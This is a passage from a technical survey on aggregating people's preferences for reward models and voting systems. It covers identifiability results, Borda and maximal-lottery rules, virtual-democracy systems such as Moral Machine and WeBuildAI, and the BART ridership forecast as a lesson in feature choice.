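With so few answers from each person, we can no longer work out individual preferences. At best, we can learn the distribution of preferences in the population, meaning how many people have each set of weights. That would be enough to calculate a vote on a new option, but single answers leave much of the distribution unknown.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three populations that each split 50 to 50 on the same pair of options. In the first, everyone is torn. In the second, half the people firmly prefer one option and half firmly prefer the other. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice.

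| Population | Two different people disagree | A person contradicts their own earlier answer | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firmly split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice reveals the firm split, and letting people abstain reveals the lack of preferences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in mixed cases, the gap between the first two columns is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their average answer. Anonymous single answers determine neither this quantity nor the share of people without a preference, however many people take part. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their preferences. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, random answers would look like firm disagreement,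 so the question should be asked again much later or in a different form.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out what one answer per person can and cannot determine about new options. The paper assumes that preferences are linear, that each person's weights form a vector of length 1, and that researchers can find a pair of options that differ in any chosen direction. In the main version of the model, people also answer without error.

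An example with two features shows what goes missing. In population A, half the people have weights (1,0) and half have (−1,0). In population B, half have (0,1) and half have (0,−1). To avoid ties, suppose that each group's weights vary a little around these values. Both populations then split 50 to 50 on every pair, so single comparisons cannot tell them apart. Now let a new option N = (0,1) compete with the old options P = (1,0) and Q = (−1,0), with each person voting for their favourite:

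| | Votes for P | Votes for Q | Votes for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Population B | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The new option wins in one population and gets no votes in the other.

Single comparisons are still enough for some purposes. They give the vote on any new pair, provided that researchers can ask about old options that differ in the same direction. They also give the population's average weights θ̄. Let Q₁(q) be the share of people who prefer a difference in direction q. Then

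θ̄ = (1/c) · (average of Q₁(q)·q over all directions q)

To see why, take one person and average all the directions that this person prefers. These directions lie symmetrically around the person's weights, so their sideways components cancel. The average therefore points in the same direction as the weights, and its length c is the same for everyone. Averaging over people and dividing by c gives θ̄, and θ̄·x is the average utility of any new option with features x. The length c is about 0.32 for two features and 0.014 for 768, so the signal is weak when there are many features.

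The assumption that everyone's weights have length 1 does a lot of work here, because it puts everyone's utilities on a common scale.

Aiyer and Shao drop this assumption and get a less favourable result. They try to rank a fixed list of AI models by average utility, with no features connecting the models and no link between one user's preferences and another's. Answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which compresses large differences in utility. Without different directions to average over, this compression does not cancel out, so one answer per person is not enough to recover the ranking, even with unlimited people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average rewards, and Halpern and colleagues review how much this can reduce welfare when developers optimize a system on sparse comparisons.

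Repeating the question helps surprisingly quickly. Suppose a user compares the same two models d times on the same task, and the first wins W times. Aiyer and Shao estimate the utility difference as

(1/β) · (H(W) − H(d − W))

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, H(0) = 0, and β is a known constant that measures how consistently people choose. If β is 1 and the true difference is 1, this estimate averages 0.46 with one answer, 0.82 with three and 0.99 with ten. The error shrinks exponentially, so detecting a ten times smaller gap between two models takes only a fixed number of extra repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, though one of their methods needs only a constant number of answers per user and task on average. All this assumes that people answer the same question afresh each time, which is hard to believe of someone who sees the same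 two texts ten times in a row.

### Two answers, or one answer about strength

In the linear model, a second comparison per person makes a much bigger difference. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights. To tell populations A and B apart, it is enough to ask each person to compare N with P and N with Q, because nobody in A prefers N both times, while half of B does. The full distribution also determines how people would vote among ten or a hundred options, including new ones.

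The proof uses the fact that reversing the signs of all a person's weights also reverses their answer to every comparison. As a result, one answer per person determines the population average of every quantity that changes sign with the weights, such as a weight or its cube. It does not determine the averages of quantities that stay the same, such as the square of a weight, which shows how spread out people's views are. But every polynomial term that stays the same, including a square, is a product of two quantities that change sign, and researchers can estimate the averages of these products from two answers per person. Together, all these averages determine the distribution of weights.

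One answer per person can also be enough if it includes how strong the preference is. Ge and colleagues consider asking whether someone prefers a to b by more than a certain margin. For almost every margin between 0 and 1, the answers determine the whole distribution. This requires pairs whose differences are known in size as well as direction, and "strongly" has to mean the same margin to everyone. The last condition seems the hardest to meet because people use rating scales so differently.

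For language models, finding the pairs may be the main obstacle. Researchers would have to produce pairs of texts that differ in any chosen direction of a space with hundreds of dimensions, and ask about all directions equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy also use this second condition to restore unanimity. The required number of people grows only polynomially with the number of features, but estimating the spread of views involves dividing by c², which is about 0.0002 for 768 features. The theorem is better evidence that a second question is worth asking than that anyone could map the full range of opinions about chatbot answers.

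### The best of three

Asking people to choose the best of three options is another way to get more information from each respondent. The chosen option beats both of the others, so one answer contains two comparisons by the same person.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows the benefit of asking people to choose among three options instead of two when they answer with Bradley-Terry noise. Suppose half of a population has weights β and the other half has −β. On any pair, the two groups' choice probabilities average 50%, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But if three options score 2, 0 and −2 for one half and −2, 0 and 2 for the other, both halves choose the middle option with probability 1/(1 + e² + e⁻²), or about 12%. An indifferent population would choose it 33% of the time.

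By a theorem from econometrics that Chidambaram and colleagues adopt, one such choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

- people choose among at least three options
- extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of all powers of the weights to determine the distribution
- the features of the options vary freely in every direction around zero
- the options that people see do not depend on their preferences.

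The last condition fails if, for example, people write their own prompts and those who dislike chatty answers mostly ask about programming. Chidambaram and colleagues also note that many pairs per person would be enough instead, but each person's number of pairs has to grow with the number of features.

In their test with simulated people, best-of-three choices gave a modest gain over pairs. They created three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person make one choice among short self-descriptions. They then used a method that sorts people into types and trains one language model per type. For the two opposite types, it predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when trained on pairs, and 58.4% for both when trained on best-of-three choices. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types and plenty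 of data reached 71–77%, so the distribution was still hard to learn in practice, even though it can be identified in theory.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different model, in which people's utilities for a list of options follow a joint normal distribution. Its correlations show, for instance, whether people who like one film also tend to like another. Pairwise choices are compatible with infinitely many sets of correlations, while best-of-three choices determine them uniquely, up to the arbitrary zero point and scale of the utilities. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options and can become enormous if some orderings of three options are very rare.

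In one simulation with strong correlations and equally popular options, a model fitted to choices between pairs predicted further choices no better than chance, while a model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three choices and 65% with pairs, but a simple model without correlations reached 66%. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The simple model's best two-dish menu was two kinds of tuna. The model with correlations replaced one with sea urchin, which many people love and many others dislike.

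Questions about three options at a time are not always enough. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) constructs a population whose opinions cluster around one peak and others whose opinions cluster around two, and no amount of data on pairs and triples can tell them apart. Pairs alone are enough for the measures of disagreement the paper studies if preferences have a suitable structure, such as a single left-to-right scale on which everyone likes options less the further they are from a personal favourite. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, likewise found that without a model based on features, choices from varying sets of products only partly determine how preferences are distributed. The number of answers needed therefore depends on the assumed structure, and respondents' choices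 among old options may not reveal whether that structure also holds for new ones.

### Response times

Websites can record how long people take to choose without asking them anything extra. Close decisions tend to take longer, so response times help show how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses them to predict the choices of people whose preferences were not in the training data. The model is a small neural network that receives some of a new person's choices and predicts the next one without further training. Given choices alone, its predictions stay wrong for some people even with unlimited examples. Sun and colleagues prove that adding response times allows the model to recover the new person's weights, and they report much better predictions on simulated and real decisions.

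The failure is a limit of their network, which can apply only one fixed linear correction to a summary of the person's answers, though they describe it as a basic limit of pairwise choices. If a person follows the Bradley-Terry formula and gives unlimited, varied answers, ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights from choices alone. Response times are more valuable when each person gives only a few answers.

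The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains how response times help. Evidence for one option over the other builds up at a rate v, the strength of the preference, but fluctuates randomly along the way. The person decides when it reaches a threshold a. With a threshold of 1, someone with strength 1 picks the preferred option 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Someone with strength 2 picks it 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units. The share of choices rises by only 10 percentage points, while the average time falls by more than a third. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/a, so it doubles when the strength doubles.

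In this model, even one timed answer per person can distinguish an indifferent population from a split one. Indifferent people take 1 unit of time on average, while two opposed groups with strength 2 take 0.48. This comparison works only if everyone has the same threshold and researchers can subtract reading time, which may be most of the total for chatbot answers. Indifferent people in a hurry, with a threshold of about 0.69, would also average 0.48 units and split 50 to 50. Asking everyone the same question again would separate these two populations, because people in the opposed groups would nearly always repeat their answers, while the hurried people would change theirs half the time.

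## Predicting each person's vote or fitting one shared score

Designs for turning people's answers into one verdict on a new option differ mainly in when they combine people's views. A developer can predict how each respondent would vote on the new option and then count the predicted votes, or pool everyone's answers into a single score from the start. A less common design also pools the answers, but it predicts what share of people would prefer one option to the other in each pair, without scoring individual options.

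| Design | Fitted quantity | Answers needed | Verdict on new options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter models | Each person's weights | Many per person | A voting rule applied to predicted votes |
| Shared score | One score per option | One per person is enough, even anonymous | The option with the highest score |
| Pairwise model | The share preferring one option to another | As for a shared score, but usually more in total | A lottery that no option beats on average |

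### The Moral Machine voting system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, modelled each voter separately. Their system decides what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and every possible action would kill someone. They intended it as a last resort, for cases that neither engineering nor the law resolves. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 such dilemmas per session, each with two possible outcomes. The data set contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each.

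The system describes an outcome by 23 features. They cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, how many characters there are of each of 20 types (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and the total number of characters. After data collection, the system has three steps:

1. Learning. Each person i gets weights θᵢ, and the probability that they choose x over z is Φ(θᵢ·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted weights are those that make the person's recorded choices most probable.
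2. Summarizing. The system averages everyone's weights into a single list, θ̄. A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
3. Voting. In a new dilemma with any number of outcomes, the system picks the outcome with the highest θ̄·x.

A theorem about swap-dominance justifies the last step, even though the step doesn't count any votes. It concerns a population in which every voter has the weights θ̄, with independent random noise added to the utility of each option. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, the ranking a, b, c must be at least as common as b, a, c.

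Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in this imaginary population, an option with a higher value of θ̄·x swap-dominates any option with a lower value. They also prove that an option that swap-dominates all others wins, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for rising in someone's ranking. Suppose a swap-dominates all others, but such a rule elected b and not a. Exchanging a and b in the rankings of the surplus of voters who rank a above b only helps b and hurts a, so a must still lose. But the result is the original election with the names of a and b exchanged, so a must win, which is a contradiction.

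The most common voting rules therefore all agree with step 3. The theorem also implies that removing a losing option cannot change the Borda winner in the imaginary population, although it can with real votes.

In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the agreement between rules to weaker forms of dominance, such as being preferred by a majority. They see this agreement as an advantage for a designer, who can justify a decision by the good properties of many rules.

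However, this agreement comes from the averaging, and the actual voters may be much more divided. In the earlier example, three people's strengths of preference for option a over option b are +1, +1 and −3. The system picks b, although the three voter models give option a 56% of the expected vote. The choice of rule matters a great deal in such a population, and averaging the voters into one summary already commits the system to deciding by average strength.

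Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choice with the Borda winner among votes drawn from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how much averaging changes the result, and they would be just as high if the individual models predicted people's votes badly. The researchers could not test the models against the true collective choice, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma.

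They did test the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the learned models produced the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

Each real voter gave only about 14 answers, and there are 23 features. With so few answers, some set of weights will usually reproduce all of a person's choices. Doubling those weights makes the choices even more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum, and the size of the fitted weights depends on when the fitting procedure stops. People whose fitted weights are large then have more influence on the average.

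Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in the individual models to cancel out across so many people. That is plausible for random errors but not for errors shared by all the models. For example, the features omit the likelihood and severity of injuries, so adding voters cannot show how people would weigh a small risk of death against a certain broken leg.

### Food donations and prediction errors

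The design works better with fewer voters and more answers from each. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) built a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Models of the people involved vote on which organization should get each donation. Twenty-three donors, recipients, volunteers and staff members took part at first, and 15 completed all the individual sessions.

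Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance from the donor, local poverty rate and time since the last donation. They could also set the importance of each feature by hand. They then looked at example decisions from the model fitted to their comparisons and the one they had set by hand, and chose the model that represented them better, so each person checked how their own views had been extended. For every new donation, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The people who eat the food had no vote, and Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent them.

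*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the term virtual democracy for systems that hold elections using predicted votes. The food system's models used seven features and roughly 100 answers per person, and predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules still give the right result when the other 10% are wrong.

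Suppose there are many options, and 60% of voters rank a first and b second, while the other 40% rank b first and a last. The majority prefers a to b. Models tend to mispredict the order of options that a voter ranks close together, so suppose a model predicts the order of a and b correctly for 75% of the first group and all of the second. Predicted support for a over b is then 0.6 × 75% = 45%, which reverses the majority, and adding more voters makes the reversal more certain.

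Using such a construction, Kahng and colleagues prove that prediction errors can make every rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency fail. The Borda rule is more robust. If one option's Borda score is far enough above another's, the probability that the predicted votes reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became rare as the gap in scores widened.

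The proof assumes that the errors are independent across voters and scatter around each person's true ranking. If all the models lack a relevant feature, such as whether a pantry has a freezer, they will err in the same direction, and averaging won't cancel the errors. Robustness also doesn't make the Borda rule the right choice. In the example, it ranks b above a with or without prediction errors, and someone who thinks the majority should decide would consider that ranking wrong in both cases.

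Most data sets contain far fewer than 100 answers per person. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, name this as a main difficulty and let the models share what they can. Person i's score for an option is

rᵢ(x) = θᵢ·ψ(x)

where ψ reduces the option's features to a short list of numbers. Everyone's answers together determine ψ. If it reduces 768 features to five, each person's own answers have to determine only five weights. The price is an assumption that people differ along the same few dimensions. Somebody who cares about a sixth will get a model that cannot express it.

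When even five weights are too many, Park and colleagues sort people into clusters and fit one model per cluster. They also consider respondents who exaggerate to pull the combined result towards their own view, and design a system of charges that makes honest answers the best strategy.

### Votes on newly written statements

Language models have made it possible to predict votes on texts that did not exist when people gave their opinions. The Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) helps a group agree on a joint statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes its voting procedure. Group members write down their opinions, from which a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner. The machine produces four winners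 in this way, and the members then vote on these.

The members read 4 of the 64 statements. A prediction error can eliminate a statement they would have liked, but no statement can win without their votes. In the experiments, groups that used the machine moved towards a common position.

*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish and colleagues, instead aims for a set of statements that together represent a population. It uses generative queries, which produce a new statement to suit particular people, and discriminative queries, which return a person's opinion of a statement. If a language model answers both, it predicts people's opinions of statements that it wrote and they never read. An error in predicting someone's views then affects both which statements are written and which are selected.

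Chooi and colleagues object to the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose a language model produces 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement to the neutral ones, the Schulze rule elects it.

They propose a requirement that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if all of its members prefer enough other statements to it, where "enough" means that

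(group's share of voters) + (share of statements that all its members prefer) > 1 + ε

With ε = 0, a group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In the example, a minority of 49% prefers 99% of the statements to the insult, well above the 51% threshold for a group of that size. The percentages of statements are out of everything the language model might write, including statements it never produces.

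One can find a statement that no group can block by generating a sample of statements, then repeatedly picking a voter at random and removing the remaining statement that voter likes least, until one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that this last statement very probably meets the requirement, however many voters and possible statements there are. The method needs no features, because voters judge the winning statement directly and the unseen statements matter only as alternatives to it.

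By the paper's formula, however, the guarantee requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many rounds of elimination for 95% certainty with ε = 0.1.

Far smaller samples did well in their experiments. A language model simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds, each ranking 100 statements on each of six political topics. The voting rules used only 20 voters' rankings of 20 statements. The table gives the smallest ε (lower is better) at which no group could block the winner, averaged over repeated runs on abortion, the most divisive topic for these rules.

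| Method | Average ε |
|---|---|
| A rule based on vetoes | 0.0008 |
| Borda rule | 0.0075 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 |

Another test used only conservative voters and had a language model write the common-ground statement. Without any information about the voters, the model's statements averaged 0.28 on abortion, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement from the pool. With descriptions of 20 voters, the average improved to 0.11, while the veto rule stayed near 0.001. General knowledge of what people agree on was a poor substitute for these voters' rankings. All the voters were simulated, so the experiments compare voting rules but don't show how real people would have voted.

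### Why a pooled fit ranks by Borda score

Most reward models fit one score to everyone's answers instead of modeling each voter. Such a fit ranks options by their Borda score when data is unlimited and each option has its own score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Fix one prompt. Let q(z) be the share of option z among the options compared, and let P(y,z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. If an option meets itself, count a tie, so P(y,y) = 1/2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same convention. The Borda score of y is its average share of the vote:

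B(y) = Σ q(z) · P(y,z), summed over all options z

The Bradley-Terry fit chooses scores r that minimize

L(r) = −Σ q(y) · q(z) · P(y,z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all y and z

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Each pair of options appears twice in this sum, once in each order. Collecting the terms that contain r(y) gives the derivative

∂L/∂r(y) = q(y) · Σ q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y,z)]

At the minimum the derivative is zero. If y occurs in the data, q(y) is positive, so the remaining sum must be zero:

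Σ q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ q(z) · P(y,z) = B(y)

The left side is the share of the vote that the fitted model predicts for y, averaged over its opponents. The fit matches every option's average exactly, though it may get individual pairs wrong. The function f(t) = Σ q(z) · σ(t − r(z)) is the same for every option and always increases with t. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

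The proof requires only that the minimum exists, not that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The minimum doesn't exist if, for example, one option wins every comparison, because its score then grows without limit.

It does require that somebody compared the option. If y is unseen, q(y) = 0 and the derivative is zero whatever score y has, so the data leave r(y) completely open. Features close this gap, but they also weaken the theorem. If the score is a weighted sum of features, setting the derivatives with respect to the weights to zero gives only

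Σ q(y) · [f(r(y)) − B(y)] · y = 0

where the last y stands for the option's list of features. The predicted averages can now be too high for some options and too low for others, as long as the errors cancel for each feature. The ranking by Borda score is no longer guaranteed, even for options that people compared.

### A third option that decides between two others

Return to the example in which 60% of respondents rank a, b, c and 40% rank b, c, a. The majority prefers a to b, but the Borda rule may not, depending on how common c is. With self-comparisons counted as ties, the Borda scores are

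B(a) = 0.5·q(a) + 0.6·q(b) + 0.6·q(c)

B(b) = 0.4·q(a) + 0.5·q(b) + 1·q(c)

Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.1·q(a) − 0.1·q(b) + 0.4·q(c). Since the three shares add up to 1, this equals 0.5·q(c) − 0.1, which is positive exactly when q(c) is above 20%.

| Share of c among the options compared | Borda score of a | Borda score of b | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | a |
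| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | tie |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | b |

(The table assumes that a and b are equally common.)

People's preferences are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how often the data contain c, an option that everyone likes less than b. With equal shares, the Bradley-Terry fit puts b about 0.31 above a and so predicts that 58% of people prefer b to a, when 40% do. For a chatbot, the share of c depends mostly on how often the language model happened to produce answers like it.

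Later training can magnify this small difference. In the standard setup, optimizing a language model against the score multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score. If the optimization is strong enough to multiply score differences by ten, an advantage of 0.31 multiplies the ratio of b's probability to a's by about 21.

One can still argue for b, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of respondents rank a last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable over options with narrower but stronger support. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Both views are defensible, but neither is a reason for the winner to depend on whether c makes up 19% or 21% of the data.

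### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A pairwise model avoids this dependence by keeping the shares P(y,z) separate. It takes two options and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, so its predictions can form a cycle. To choose among the options, one then looks for a maximal lottery. Let

M(y,z) = P(y,z) − P(z,y)

be the margin by which people prefer y to z. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option so that its average margin against any single option, and therefore against any other lottery, is never negative. A theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann about two-player games guarantees that at least one exists.

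In the 60/40 example, a beats both of its rivals, so the maximal lottery always picks a, however common c is in the data. It mixes options only when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. The margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives

| Option | Probability | Lottery's average margin against it |
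|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | (1/2)·(−0.1) + (1/6)·0.3 = 0 |
| B | 1/2 | (1/3)·0.1 + (1/6)·(−0.2) = 0 |
| C | 1/6 | (1/3)·(−0.3) + (1/2)·0.2 = 0 |

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Two models answer the same prompt, and the pairwise model predicts which answer people would prefer. The goal of training is a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no further constraints, the resulting model draws its answers from a maximal lottery. In practice the possible answers are unlimited, so the model trains against versions of itself, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

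The method also has an advantage if the aim is average benefit. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by a constant β. The larger β is, the more consistently people choose and the less their choices reveal about how much they care. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of what the rule picks, in the worst case. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the Borda rule's distortion is at most

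β · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is just over 5 when β = 5. Earlier work had only shown a limit that grows with the square of β. For large β the true figure for the Borda rule is close to β, whereas a maximal lottery needs only about β/2. Halpern and colleagues report that no rule based on one anonymous comparison per person can do better. These are worst cases, and they say little about how the rules compare on a typical prompt.

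A maximal lottery shares power between groups only when majority preferences form a cycle. If 51% prefer a and 49% prefer b, it picks a every time. It is also highly sensitive to small errors. In the earlier example of prediction errors in virtual democracy with many options, a is the Condorcet winner in the true votes and b in the predicted ones, so all the probability moves from a to b. The penalty for moving away from the original language model makes such jumps less abrupt.

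Keeping the pairs separate does nothing to supply missing votes. The model still has to predict them from features, and it has more to learn from the same answers. A simple pairwise model that allows cycles is

log-odds of preferring x to y = w·(x − y) + xᵀAy

where A is a table of numbers that changes sign when x and y swap places. With 768 features, w contains 768 unknown numbers and A another 294,528. Developers can restrict A to a simpler form, but then they are again assuming a structure that the old comparisons may not confirm. Training by self-play relies heavily on those assumptions, because both of the answers in each comparison are usually new.

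## Choosing how options are described

A new option's score depends only on its features, so two options with the same features get the same score. Whoever chooses the features therefore decides which opinions about old options carry over to new ones.

Transport planners had this problem long before developers of reward models did, because they had to forecast how many people would use railways that nobody had ridden. Unlike most developers, they could later check their forecasts by counting passengers.

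### The forecast for San Francisco's BART railway

In the early 1970s, the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) electric railway was under construction around San Francisco. Planners then relied mainly on gravity models, which divide a region into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and falls as the travel time between them rises. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that such models were very hard to apply usefully to an entirely new railway. He proposed modeling individual commuters' choices instead.

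His team described each way of getting to work by attributes such as its cost, the time on board and the time spent walking. Nobody had travelled by BART yet, but the researchers could calculate these attributes from a simulation of the network. They used a multinomial logit model, in which a commuter chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)), summed over all available options j

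Here V(i) is a weighted sum of the option's attributes and the commuter's circumstances, such as the number of cars in the household. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) gives the weights of a model fitted to 771 commuters before BART opened. Each minute of walking per day had a weight of −0.0689, so adding ten minutes of walking to an option halved the odds of choosing it over another. Ten extra minutes on a bus multiplied the odds by 0.77. To extend the model to BART, the researchers assumed that a minute's walk is equally unpleasant whether it leads to a bus or a train. They could then calculate V for the new options and add them to the sum.

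McFadden reports forecasting that BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He attributes the official forecast of about 15% to loose gravity-model calculations and some boosterism. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), before the trains ran he projected only half as many riders as BART expected. His other predictions were less accurate, at 14.9% for buses (actual 12.2%) and 55.8% for driving alone (actual 59.9%).

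The model did worse in Train's before-and-after test. It treated reaching a BART station on foot, by bus and by car as three separate options. It predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did (four people in the sample). Train then removed those four people and the walking option and recalculated all the shares. McFadden's figures match this second calculation, which leaves out the option the model predicted worst.

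| Way of getting to work | Full forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The full forecast for BART was closer to the official 15% than to the actual 6.8%. The near-perfect match in the last two columns was also partly luck. Only about 40 of the people behind the 6.2% used BART, so that share is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

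### What the description of BART left out

Train looked for the cause in models fitted after BART opened. Commuters might have minded a minute on a comfortable train less than a minute on a bus, or a walk through a station car park more than a walk along a pavement. He compared how much they minded walking, waiting for the first train or bus, waiting for transfers and time on board, and found no significant difference between BART and buses in any of them. For the attributes in the model, commuters' preferences about bus travel carried over to trains.

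The problem was in the model's constants. A logit model usually gives each option a constant, which represents the average effect of everything the attributes omit. The researchers could not estimate BART's constants before it had passengers, so they used the bus constants, giving walking to BART the same constant as walking to a bus. In the model Train fitted afterwards, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. By a rough calculation from the predicted and actual shares, the omitted factors deterred people at least as much as 37 extra minutes of walking a day would have.

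The separate corrections that Nasipuri and colleagues add to a weighted sum have the same limitation, because a new option has no correction of its own. One can borrow a correction from a similar option, but somebody has to judge which old option the new one resembles. In 1972, for example, it probably seemed reasonable to treat a walk to a train like a walk to a bus.

Train also suspected errors in the data on familiar options. Average walking times to the bus in the data from before BART opened were 1.78 times as long as in the later data, although the bus network had hardly changed. The later figures came from a simulation of the network planned for 1980. The researchers had removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but kept the short walking times those lines would have allowed. This would explain why the model still predicted too many bus passengers. Train called both explanations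 tentative.

McFadden himself concluded that researchers should ask people many more questions about carefully described hypothetical choices. The answers show how people perceive a new option, which a list of times and prices may not show.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Another possible cause was a well-known weakness of the logit formula itself. The ratio of two options' probabilities is

P(i) / P(j) = exp(V(i) − V(j))

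and does not depend on what else is available. This is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, for probabilities instead of rankings. It is very convenient, and Train notes that without it the team could not have forecast the use of a new kind of transport at all. But it produces absurd forecasts when a new option closely resembles an old one.

In the standard example, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, so V is the same for both options. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the two buses should share the existing passengers. But the logit model gives all three options equal V, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each.

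| Option | Before | Logit forecast | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Red bus | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Blue bus | – | 33% | 25% |

More data on cars and red buses would not correct the forecast, and neither would better attributes, since the buses really are alike. The formula has to represent the fact that they are substitutes for each other. A nested logit model does this by splitting the decision into two steps, first between car and bus and then between the buses. In the example, the share for both buses together becomes

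2^s / (1 + 2^s)

where s is a number between 0 and 1. With s = 1 this is two thirds, as in the ordinary model, and with s = 0 it is one half. But someone has to put the two buses in the same group, and s has to come from data on people who switch between similar options, or from an assumption.

The original model predicted 37% too many public transport users. Train then tried two models that put all public transport in one group. One described public transport by the traveller's most likely option only, and still predicted 35% too many users. The other combined the attributes of all the options and predicted 22% too many. Train concluded that the formula's weakness may have contributed to the error but was not the main cause.

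### Near-duplicate answers

A reward model usually compares only two options at a time, so its prediction for the car against the red bus would stay at 50% however many blue buses there were. Near-duplicates cause problems during fitting because, as the previous section showed, the standard fit follows the Borda score. This score is an option's average share of the vote against all the options in the data, including a 50% tie with itself, so an opponent that appears in five versions counts five times.

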